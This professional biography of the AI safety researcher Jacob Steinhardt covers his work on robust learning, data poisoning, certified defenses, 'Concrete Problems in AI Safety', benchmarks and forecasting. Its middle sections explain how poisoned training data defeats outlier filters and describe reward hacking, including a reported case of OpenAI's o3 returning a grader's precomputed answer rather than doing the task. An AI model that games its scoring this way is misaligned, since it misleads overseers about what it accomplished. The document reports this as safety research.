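# Jacob Steinhardt: a professional biography

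## Mathematics at MIT and a Stanford doctorate on learning from corrupted data, 2007–2018

Jacob Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab that opened in October 2024. His main research goal, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, is to make machine learning systems reliable and aligned with human values. A machine learning model is a program whose behavior depends on numbers that a computer adjusts until the program fits a collection of examples, called its training data. Today's chatbots and AI agents are built on language models, which are neural networks (models made of layers of simple arithmetic units) trained to predict text. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers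 and users intend.

### Before the doctorate

In 2007, as an eleventh-grader at Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology in Alexandria, Virginia, Steinhardt was one of twelve winners of the USA Mathematical Olympiad. More than 225,000 students had entered the contests leading up to it, according to the organizer, MAA (2007). The same year he took third place in the Siemens Competition, a national research contest for high-school students. His entry was about Cayley graphs of permutations, networks in which each point is one ordering of n objects and each line is a permitted rearrangement.

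Steinhardt then published two papers in the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, which his entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists under 2009 and 2010. One is about coloring the odd-distance graph, which joins two points of the plane whenever the distance between them is an odd whole number. The other is about permutations that rise within some blocks and fall within others.

As an undergraduate at MIT, Steinhardt worked with the roboticist Russ Tedrake on a problem closer to his later interests. Random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, may eventually push a robot out of any region its designers consider safe, so Steinhardt and Tedrake put an upper bound on the probability that this happens within a fixed time. The work was a best student paper finalist at the 2011 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, and a journal version came out in 2012. Steinhardt also worked with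 the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani on Bayesian models with many levels. Their 2011 workshop abstract covered ways in which such models misbehave as the number of levels grows, and their 2012 conference paper covered a family of starting assumptions for them.

In 2012 the Hertz Foundation named him a fellow, listing his field as computer science and his school as MIT. That year he also helped create the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC). According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, the other founders were Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang.

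### Resilience

Steinhardt's adviser at Stanford was Percy Liang, who later became an adviser to Transluce as well. The first papers of the doctorate, from 2014 and 2015, had little to do with corrupted data. Most were on algorithms for predicting structured outputs, and one, with the statistician John Duchi, was on how well a learner can do when its memory is limited. From 2016 the main subject was robust learning, meaning learning methods whose error stays bounded when part of the data is wrong or hostile. (In the same years he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and consulted part-time for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.)

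The simplest version of the problem is estimating a mean, which Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) set up as a game in *Resilience*. Alice receives a set of honest points, adds her own until hers make up a share ε of the total, and gives them all to Bob. Bob must then find a value close to the mean of the honest points, using a method Alice knows in advance.

In one dimension, Bob can use familiar tools such as the median. But an image or a document is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and with that many dimensions, discarding points far from the rest stops working. In d dimensions, honest points are commonly at distances on the order of √d from one another. Alice can place all her points at an ordinary distance and in the same direction, so that no single point looks odd but together they shift the mean by roughly ε√d.

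Bob has to assume something about the honest points, and a weak assumption called resilience is enough. A set is resilient if deleting a few of its points can't move its mean much. Formally, a set S is resilient with parameters (σ, δ) if every subset containing at least a 1 − δ share of S has a mean within σ of the mean of S.

Resilience is enough for Bob to estimate the mean of the honest points to within 2σ. Suppose there are n points, a fraction ε < 1/2 of them are Alice's, and the honest set S of the other (1 − ε)n points is resilient with parameters σ and δ = ε/(1 − ε). Bob looks for any set S′ of (1 − ε)n points that is resilient with the same σ and δ. One must exist, because S itself qualifies. Each set leaves out only εn points, so S and S′ share at least (1 − 2ε)n points, which is at least a fraction (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε) = 1 − δ of each. This overlap is large enough that resilience puts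 its mean within σ of the means of both S and S′, so those two means differ by at most 2σ. Bob reports the mean of S′. Some of Alice's points may be in S′, but they can do little harm, because S′ would not be resilient if deleting them moved its mean far.

For example, 100 numbers might consist of 45 nines, 45 elevens and 10 planted values of 1,000. Their mean is 109 and their median is 11, while the true mean is 10. Here ε is 0.1 and δ is 1/9, so the test checks how far the mean of a set of 90 points can move when 10 of them are deleted. The mean of the honest set moves most when Alice deletes 10 nines or 10 elevens. Deleting 10 nines leaves 80 numbers that add up to 810, with a mean of 10.125, so σ is 0.125 and the method errs by at most 0.25. In this case Bob gets exactly 10, because only the set of 90 honest numbers passes. Even a set with a single planted value fails, because its mean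 drops from about 21 to about 10 when that value is deleted. The bound of 0.25 holds for any other ten values Alice might have chosen, including ones too close to 9 and 11 to pick out by inspection.

The search is impractical for large datasets because the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the size of the data. There are already about 17 trillion ways to choose 90 numbers out of 100. Resilience determines whether accurate estimation is possible when computing time is ignored, and for many kinds of data it is. If the variance is at most σ₀² in every direction, the set is resilient with σ on the order of σ₀√ε, a bound that does not depend on the number of dimensions.

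To obtain an algorithm that runs in reasonable time, Steinhardt and colleagues proved that a resilient set contains a core of at least half its points whose variance is bounded in every direction. This holds for ordinary Euclidean distance and some others, but not for every way of measuring distance. A computer can check variance quickly. The algorithm finds the direction in which the data spread most and, if the spread is larger than uncorrupted data would produce, filters out the points responsible. With up to a quarter of the data corrupted, the error is again of the order of σ₀√ε.

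Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, and separately Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala, had already published efficient algorithms for corrupted high-dimensional data in 2016. For data that follow a bell curve, the Diakonikolas group's error was smaller than in *Resilience*, roughly proportional to ε. *Resilience* also acknowledged that special cases of its criterion were already implicit in earlier proofs. Steinhardt and his co-authors isolated the criterion, showed that it suffices by itself, and used it on problems as different as estimating a mean and finding communities in a network.

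### When most of the data is bad

The overlap argument fails when ε reaches one half, because two sets that each contain half the data may have no points in common. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) had addressed this case a few months earlier, allowing the uncorrupted fraction of the data, α, to be small.

If only half the data are honest, an adversary can copy their pattern and shift the copy far away, so no method can tell which half is real. List-decodable learning, which Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008, returns a short list of answers rather than one, and guarantees that at least one of them is accurate. If 30 of 100 values lie near 10, 35 near 500 and 35 near −200, a list of 10, 500 and −200 contains an accurate answer whichever group is honest.

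The learner can then use a few trusted points to pick one of the candidates. Charikar and colleagues called this the semi-verified model, in which the learner has a large untrusted data set and a handful of points that somebody has carefully checked. In the example, one checked value of 9 is enough to choose. In general, choosing among m candidates takes a number of trusted points that grows only with the logarithm of m. They had in mind crowdsourced data, where it is too expensive to check everything but affordable to check a little.

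Their algorithm gives every data point its own estimate of the answer and requires all the estimates to lie inside one small ellipse. A false point can affect the estimates of genuine points only by stretching the ellipse. If it stretches the ellipse noticeably, the algorithm removes it and starts again; otherwise, it does little damage. For problems such as estimating a mean, the algorithm then groups the remaining estimates into clusters, repeats the procedure inside each and reports one candidate answer per cluster.

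When the honest data have variance at most σ² in every direction, the list has on the order of 1/α entries, and the best of them lies within about σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean. When at least 51% of the data are honest, a single estimate is enough. At α = 3/4 this improved on both 2016 results, but near α = 1 it was worse, because the error did not shrink to zero as the corruption disappeared. The same theorem also gives a way to sort a mixed population into its groups, by treating each group in turn as the honest data and the rest as adversarial. This requires about as much separation between groups as the best efficient methods that assumed clean data.

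Charikar and colleagues noted that their general bound was essentially vacuous for linear classification, which divides points into two classes with a flat boundary. A model that had learned nothing could satisfy the bound, which limits its use in practice.

These results are the core of Steinhardt's doctoral thesis, *Robust Learning: Information Theory and Algorithms* (2018). It starts with resilience as the condition under which learning is possible, then develops two families of efficient algorithms, with applications to mean estimation, optimization and clustering. Stanford's catalogue and Steinhardt's own page agree on the thesis title, but the Hertz Foundation's profile lists the title of the 2016 paper instead. Liang supervised the thesis, and Duchi and Valiant sat on the committee.

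### Certified defenses

The theorems above hold up to unspecified constant factors, so they do not give an error rate for a particular data set. In two papers with Liang, Steinhardt tried to supply one. At the time, researchers who proposed a defense usually tested it against known attacks, and others then found a new attack that beat it. On his student page, Steinhardt described the alternative as systems "provably secure against all attacks under a meaningful and well-defined threat model".

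*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) is about data poisoning, an attack that inserts false examples into the data a model learns from. Steinhardt and Pang Wei Koh, a fellow student, were joint first authors. In the paper, the defender discards outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the remaining data. The defender drops points that are too far from the mean of their class, or too far out along the line connecting the two class means. The attacker knows both the defense and the clean data, and can add points but not alter existing ones.

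To bound the damage, Steinhardt and his coauthors simulated a contest between an attacker and a defender. At each step, the attacker adds the data point that most increases the current model's loss while still passing the filter, and the defender adjusts the model in response. The simulation produces an upper limit on the loss any attack can cause, along with an actual attack that often comes close to that limit. The limit is approximate because it assumes that the data set is large enough for training error to resemble test error and that the filter removes nothing important from the clean data.

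They first tested a defender who knows the true class means, which no real defender does. On two image tasks, distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, they added poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data. No attack they ran pushed the error above 4%, and the certified upper limits on error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. On IMDB movie reviews, however, adding 3% poisoned data, about 750 false reviews to 25,000 real ones, raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews had 89,527 distinct words as features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive or negative, which gave an attacker many ways to make poisoned reviews that passed the filter.

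A realistic defender has to compute the class means from the poisoned data. With up to 5% poisoned data, the image tasks were still safe. At 30%, the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the animals, because the attacker could shift the means until the filter accepted the false points as normal. Robust mean estimation addresses this problem, and Steinhardt and his coauthors concluded that outlier removal must itself withstand attack. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang went further in November 2018 with *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*.

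The other paper, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), is about attacks on a trained model. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The paper covers attacks that can change every pixel of an image by up to 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Its first author was Aditi Raghunathan, another Stanford student.

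Let f(x) be the amount by which a wrong class outscores the right one on image x, so an attack succeeds when it makes f positive. For a linear classifier, the worst attack raises f by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is easy to compute. In a neural network, the slope of f changes from place to place. Some earlier defenses had flattened the slope only at the training images, and attackers found steep slopes right beside them. Raghunathan and colleagues bounded the slope everywhere the attacker could reach. Computing the steepest slope exactly is intractable, so they replaced it with a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently and whose answer here is at least the true value, though it can be higher. This bound is also differentiable, so they could add it to the training objective, which made the network easier to certify.

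The result was a small network, with one hidden layer of 500 units, for recognizing handwritten digits. It misread 4.2% of ordinary test images, and the certificate guaranteed that no attack of the permitted size could push the error above 35%. The strongest attack they tried raised the error to about 16%, so the true worst case lies between 16% and 35%. A network of the same size that they trained against attacks in the usual way had an error of only 11% under attack, but its certificate was too loose to be useful.

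J. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had meanwhile independently developed a similar method based on linear programs, with better results. They certified an error of at most 26% with the same architecture and 5.7% with deeper networks. Neither method worked well on a network trained for the other, and the error bounds in those two cases were 93% and 99%. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) addressed that problem later the same year with a tighter program, which gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without regard to it.

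Little of this applies to today's language models. The poisoning bound requires a convex loss, one where training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and Steinhardt and colleagues wrote that the bound would not hold without one. Neural networks do not meet that condition. The bound also has to be computed on clean data, so they offered it as a tool for designing defenses, not as a guarantee for a deployed system. The certificates for images cover only small changes to pixels, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can write any text.

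The underlying theory is still developing, even for objects much simpler than a language model. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) returns to the two models of *Learning from Untrusted Data* and to the problem of estimating a mean. According to the paper, earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, so using trusted points to choose from such a list gave an inaccurate answer too. Nine years after the first paper, how best to combine a little trusted data with a lot of untrusted data was still an open question, even for estimating a mean.

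## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, 2015–2019

In June 2015, partway through his doctorate, Steinhardt published the essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, mainly for other researchers. He expected AI to be good for humanity on balance, but argued that it deserved at least as much engineering care as a bridge and was not getting it. He argued more tentatively that AI able to outperform people at nearly everything would need precautions beyond ordinary engineering.

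Models in 2015 were hard to inspect and hard to divide into parts that engineers could change separately. They could also fail on data only slightly different from their training data. Steinhardt gave the example of a program for recognizing names in text, which fell from 92% to 58% accuracy on a similar-looking data set. Researchers had few practical ways to predict such a drop.

He described five ways AI might harm a large part of the world's population in the long term: AI-assisted cyberattacks, cheap autonomous weapons, a powerful system pursuing too narrow a goal, sudden mass unemployment, and governments or economies run by systems that nobody understands well enough to correct. He thought each was unlikely, but that the total risk could be large.

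Steinhardt also expected values to be harder to teach than facts. An AI system that learns a false fact will make wrong predictions, which may reveal the error, but a system that learns the wrong values might never get evidence that they are wrong. People can't simply supply the right answers either, because they are often mistaken about their own values and often act against them.

Even so, he thought some useful research could begin at once. Researchers could design algorithms that learn goals, so that programmers don't have to write them by hand. They could also work out when indirect evidence, such as human behavior, is enough to learn from. They could find ways to state precisely what a system should do, prove that it does so, and make its decisions easier to follow. They could study particular dangers, such as AI-assisted hacking and sudden unemployment, in enough detail to plan for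 them. He expected much of this work to improve existing systems as well.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out a longer agenda in the same spirit. The paper lists its six authors and their affiliations in this order: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah (both Google Brain), Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), Paul Christiano (UC Berkeley), John Schulman (OpenAI) and Dan Mané (Google Brain).

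Only Schulman gave OpenAI as his affiliation on the paper, though people often loosely describe it as OpenAI's work. Google announced it, and Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called it a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The confusion may have arisen because Amodei moved to OpenAI soon afterwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, already listed him there in September.

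Some biographies overstate Steinhardt's part in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab, credits him with writing the paper and mentions no co-authors. He is the third of six authors, and a note on the first page marks Amodei and Olah as equal contributors. The author list doesn't show who wrote which part.

Many AI researchers at the time disliked talk of distant risks. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled speakers at that summer's White House symposia insisting that talks should cover only short-term issues. Amodei and colleagues avoided this dispute by choosing problems that researchers could study with existing methods. They focused on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from a design mistake, and traced them to three sources. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

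One source is a wrong objective, where the formula the system maximizes differs from what its designers want. This can cause negative side effects. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that route is faster. Its designers could penalize it for breaking vases, but they can't list everything in the building that it should leave alone.

A general penalty for changing the environment is hard to write. If the penalty depends on how far the room has moved from its original state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything. A better penalty compares the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always safe for a robot carrying a heavy box.

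Another idea is to limit the robot's empowerment, a measure of its influence that is roughly how much information its choice of actions carries about what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the robot can only press it or not. Limiting empowerment might also lead a robot to break a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

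A wrong objective can also lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what was wanted. If the cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing few messes, it can switch off its cameras. If it is rewarded for using bleach, on the grounds that more cleaning usually takes more bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. A few real cases already existed. In one, an evolutionary algorithm set to design a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

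Accidents can also happen when an objective is right but takes too much effort to check often. The robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep a stray cellphone, and its designers can ask the office workers only occasionally whether they have lost anything. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight and suggested training a system that sees its true reward only some of the time and learns substitutes that are easier to check. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. It would also have to learn when a substitute stops working, such as when someone hides a mess under the rug.

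The remaining source of accidents is bad behavior during learning, even with the right objective. Safe exploration means trying things out without doing serious damage. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions unlike those in training, since habits a robot learns in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. Distributional shift was the problem closest to Steinhardt's own work. He had raised it in the 2015 essay, and his robust-learning papers from the same years dealt with the related problem of false training data.

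"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that bad objectives have common causes. This was its reply to the objection that each one is just a single designer's mistake, to be fixed by choosing a better objective next time. A robot can see only part of an office, for example, so any reward based on what it sees will be imperfect. A measure that normally tracks success may also stop doing so once a system tries hard to maximize it. If bad objectives do have common causes, researchers can work on those causes as well as on individual cases.

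Later evidence supports the reply. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported finding reward hacking in about 30% of attempts by OpenAI's o3 model at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it instead found and returned the correct answer that the grading software had already computed.

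On another set of tasks the rate was under 1%, apparently because the model could not read the scoring code in those tasks. The 2016 paper includes a similar remedy, isolating a system from its reward signal. But o3 seemed to understand what people wanted. METR asked it ten times whether this sort of cheating matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

Steinhardt and Schulman returned to the subject five years later with Hendrycks and Carlini. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) replaced the five problems with four broader ones: withstanding hazards, detecting them, steering AI systems, and reducing dangers in the setting where people use those systems.

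### Advising Open Philanthropy

Steinhardt was consulting part-time for Open Philanthropy while he worked on these papers. The connection went back to at least October 2013, when he and Amodei joined Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, at a meeting with MIRI about its strategy. GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures ran Open Philanthropy together in its first years.

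Steinhardt was a science advisor by August 2015, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015). The conversation was about computer security research that might take decades and matter more as AI improved. He pointed out that computer scientists could prove only simple properties of programs, such as that a number stays within a certain range, and had no mathematical language for most of what people want from a real-world system. He also worried that machine learning was drawing talented people away from security, and that AI could let a small group of hackers direct a fleet of self-driving cars.

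An early Open Philanthropy page on risks from AI names Amodei and Steinhardt as its main advisors on whether research could reduce those risks. They recommended work on learning values, on models that can detect when they are likely to be wrong, on decisions that people can understand, on reliability in new settings, and on better user interfaces. The page also quotes Steinhardt's 2015 essay on the danger of losing control of governments or economies to opaque systems.

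In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked its advisors to assess MIRI's research, according to its page about the resulting grant. Steinhardt, Amodei, Olah and Christiano reviewed four papers between them, with two of them reading each paper in detail, and then met the foundation's staff for a day. The advisors generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial to reducing risks from AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisors. The foundation gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It published the advisors' reviews without names, so Steinhardt's verdict isn't public.

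Open Philanthropy disclosed some of the overlaps between its advisors and the work it supported. When "Concrete Problems" came out, Karnofsky (2016) recommended it, in a blog post of the same title, as a guide to the research he most wanted to fund, and noted that four of its authors were "friends and technical advisors" of the foundation. MIRI picked the papers for the 2016 review itself, but the foundation asked it to favor work by newer staff, partly because older work might have included collaborations with Christiano and so raised a conflict of interest. The same page lists SPARC, the summer program that Steinhardt helped found, among the foundation's grantees.

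In May 2017 the foundation gave Stanford $1,337,600 for research by Liang, Steinhardt's adviser. Two technical advisors had reviewed the proposal and recommended the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether Steinhardt was one. The absence of a relationship disclosure proves little either way, because the foundation generally stopped publishing them in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*.

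After Steinhardt moved to Berkeley, Open Philanthropy supported his own research. In December 2019 it recommended $1,111,000 over three years (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*), and it recommended a separate $100,000 for running the lab. In May 2025 it recommended another $2,587,634 for computing (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*), bringing the three grants to about $3.8 million. The Hertz Foundation's profile, which already mentions Transluce, still calls Steinhardt a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

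### Between Stanford and Berkeley

Steinhardt finished his doctorate in 2018 and joined the Berkeley faculty in fall 2019. He wrote on his student page that he would spend some of the time in between at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, but gave no job title or dates for either. LawZero calls the OpenAI position a postdoc, while the Singapore Conference on AI, in an April 2025 biography, calls him a former research scientist there. Schmidt Sciences, which made him an AI2050 fellow in 2023, says only that he worked for OpenAI.

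The Singapore biography also lists an undated fellowship at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. The center opened in 2019, so the fellowship can't have begun earlier.

### Writing on research and policy

In 2018 Steinhardt and Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University also wrote "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", which criticizes four common faults in machine learning papers. Authors present guesses about why a method works as established explanations. They credit a new design for an improvement that came from something else, such as more careful tuning. They add mathematics that impresses readers without clarifying anything. And they use words loosely, for instance by giving a technical result a name that suggests human abilities. Steinhardt offered a 2015 paper he wrote with Liang as an example of unnecessary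 mathematics.

In February 2018, he and 25 co-authors, led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, published "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a report on threats to computer systems, physical safety and politics. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible, including the automated hacking that had worried Steinhardt in 2015. They urged policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to consider how others might misuse their results.

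In his December 2018 essay "Research as a Stochastic Decision Process", Steinhardt recommended starting an uncertain project with whatever reveals the most per unit of time about whether the project will work. In a simple case, that means the task with the highest chance of failure per day. Many people instead start with the easy parts, because finishing them feels like progress.

Suppose a project needs two tasks to succeed, and the researcher will drop it if either fails. One takes ten days and has a 50% chance of failing, or 5% per day. The other takes two days and has a 20% chance of failing, or 10% per day. Starting with the long task takes an average of 11 days, because the researcher spends ten days on it and two more in the 50% of cases where it succeeds. Starting with the short task takes an average of 10 days, because the researcher spends two days on it and ten more in the 80%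 of cases where it succeeds. The project has a 40% chance of success in either order, but doing the short task first saves a day on average, even though the long task is more likely to fail. A task that is certain to succeed should come last, even if it is easy.

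## The Berkeley research group, its students and its benchmarks, from 2019

Steinhardt joined Berkeley's statistics department as an assistant professor in fall 2019, and he also holds a post in electrical engineering and computer sciences. The funder Schmidt Sciences still lists him as an assistant professor on its page for a fellowship he won in 2023. The Singapore Conference on AI called him an associate professor in April 2025, so he was probably promoted between those dates.

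Dan Hendrycks, the first author of much of the group's early work, finished a doctorate in 2022. The title page of the thesis, *Machine Learning Safety*, names Steinhardt as chair of the committee and Dawn Song, another Berkeley professor, as co-chair. Hendrycks later became executive director of the Center for AI Safety, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*.

Steinhardt and Michael I. Jordan jointly advised Meena Jagadeesan, whose biography on Underline, a site for conference talks, describes work on machine learning in markets. A paper the three wrote with Nika Haghtalab shows that more accurate models can leave users worse off overall when the companies offering the models compete.

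Collin Burns, Ruiqi Zhong, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan, Jiahai Feng and Kayo Yin have also written papers with Steinhardt, but that doesn't prove he supervised them. Burns, for instance, gave Columbia University as an affiliation on the group's best-known paper.

### MMLU and MATH

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark, or fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Language models had already passed human scores on GLUE, a 2018 test of language skills, within a year of its release, and had roughly matched them on its harder successor about a year after that test came out. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues wanted a test of the specialized knowledge that people have to study to acquire.

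Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. To test a model, a researcher gives it up to five solved examples from the subject, followed by a new question and the word "Answer". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer.

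The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 43.9%. The three smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as guessing. UnifiedQA, which had only 11 billion parameters but extra training on answering questions, scored 48.9%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real test-takers where they had it and an educated guess elsewhere.

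GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. It could reproduce the rule for the order of operations, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects.

Steinhardt is the last of seven authors on the MMLU paper, a place that usually goes to a senior adviser in this field, and Hendrycks is the first. The paper links to Hendrycks's GitHub account for the questions and code. Some biographies credit Steinhardt with designing MMLU, but the paper contains no evidence for this and doesn't list who designed which part.

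The group's MATH benchmark followed in March 2021. Hendrycks was again first and Steinhardt last of the eight authors listed by dblp. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. The model must write out a final answer, which a program compares with the correct one, so guessing is of little use. At least one person told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do, and Steinhardt had worried about this too.

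### The forecasting contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt's group paid for a contest on Hypermind, a forecasting platform, to predict the best scores that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks. The forecasters gave probabilities for a range of possible scores on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. These were their central predictions for the first year, with the results:

| Benchmark | Predicted for June 2022 | Best actual score |
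|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing images under adversarial attack) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. A model reached that level three years early.

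The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of luck. Google's Minerva model set the record, and its results appeared on the forecast's target date. If they had appeared a day later, the official score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked too high.

Steinhardt also considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes were only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to forecast the 2026 score on MATH using software without that limit. Minerva's 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

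He concluded that AI capabilities were advancing faster than forecasters had expected and robustness more slowly, which he called somewhat worrying. The evidence on robustness was thin because it came from one image benchmark, where results fell about four points short of the forecast.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following year. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reported results of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the latter from OpenAI's GPT-4. These were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. The crowd on the forecasting platform Metaculus did slightly better than he did, and he ranked Hypermind's forecasters last that year.

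Steinhardt reviewed the reasoning behind his forecasts as well as their accuracy. He had listed most of the sources of improvement on MATH, but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. He also changed his mind about experts. The year before, he had thought their casual predictions were too cautious, but experts who made formal forecasts in a separate tournament did better than its generalist "superforecasters", people with strong records on other subjects. He noted that his own good result covered only two questions.

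GPT-4 scored within four points of the estimated human expert score on MMLU. Leading models have since passed that estimate, and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

### "More Is Different for AI"

Six months before the first contest results, Steinhardt had argued that people should expect surprises from larger models. He made a first version of the argument in October 2021 in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, a response to a Stanford report on large general-purpose models. The report named emergence as an important theme, but Steinhardt (2021) complained that it didn't follow the idea to its conclusions. His blog series "More Is Different for AI" took its title from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

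In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt (2022) defined emergence as a qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase in scale. For example, a little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction. He called the change a phase transition when it is sharp.

One of his machine learning examples was translation. When a prompt contained a few translated examples, a version of GPT-3 with 100 million parameters scored 5 on a standard measure of translation quality, while one with 400 million scored 25. Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to learn from examples in a prompt.

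Another example was "grokking", in which longer training has a similar effect without changing the model's size. After 1,000 steps of training on some artificial logic and mathematics problems, a network got every training example right but almost every new example wrong. Its accuracy on new examples began to rise sharply only after about 100,000 steps, and was nearly perfect by a million. Steinhardt also cited Pan and others in his group, who found that reward hacking sometimes appears abruptly as models grow.

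Steinhardt argued that machine learning researchers should give more weight to philosophical reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, and should prepare for failures that current models don't show. Most researchers in the field predict the future by extending measured trends. He argued that this approach undermines itself, because trends have repeatedly broken, and extending that pattern predicts that current trends will break too.

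A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that all the evidence for phase transitions came from experiments and none of it showed that philosophy predicts them any better. Steinhardt replied that he didn't consider philosophy superior. He thought the field relied about 95% on data and 5% on philosophy, and recommended a split closer to even, though he put himself at 70% data and 30% philosophy because he loves data.

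In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford raised a more damaging objection. They argued that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the models, as Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* describes. Suppose a problem has a five-digit answer, which earns credit only if every digit is right. If larger models get each digit right 50%, 70% and then 90% of the time, and errors in different digits are independent, they will get 3%, 17% and 59% of the answers right. The score seems to rise suddenly even though the underlying skill improves steadily. With measures that gave partial credit, many of the jumps disappeared.

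Du and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a smoother measure can miss the ability in question. One such measure is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better.

On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that is always certain of A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that gives each letter 25% has a score of 0.75. The second score is much better, even though neither model's answers depend on the questions. Du and colleagues found that accuracy on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold, and that the threshold was still there when they used smooth measures.

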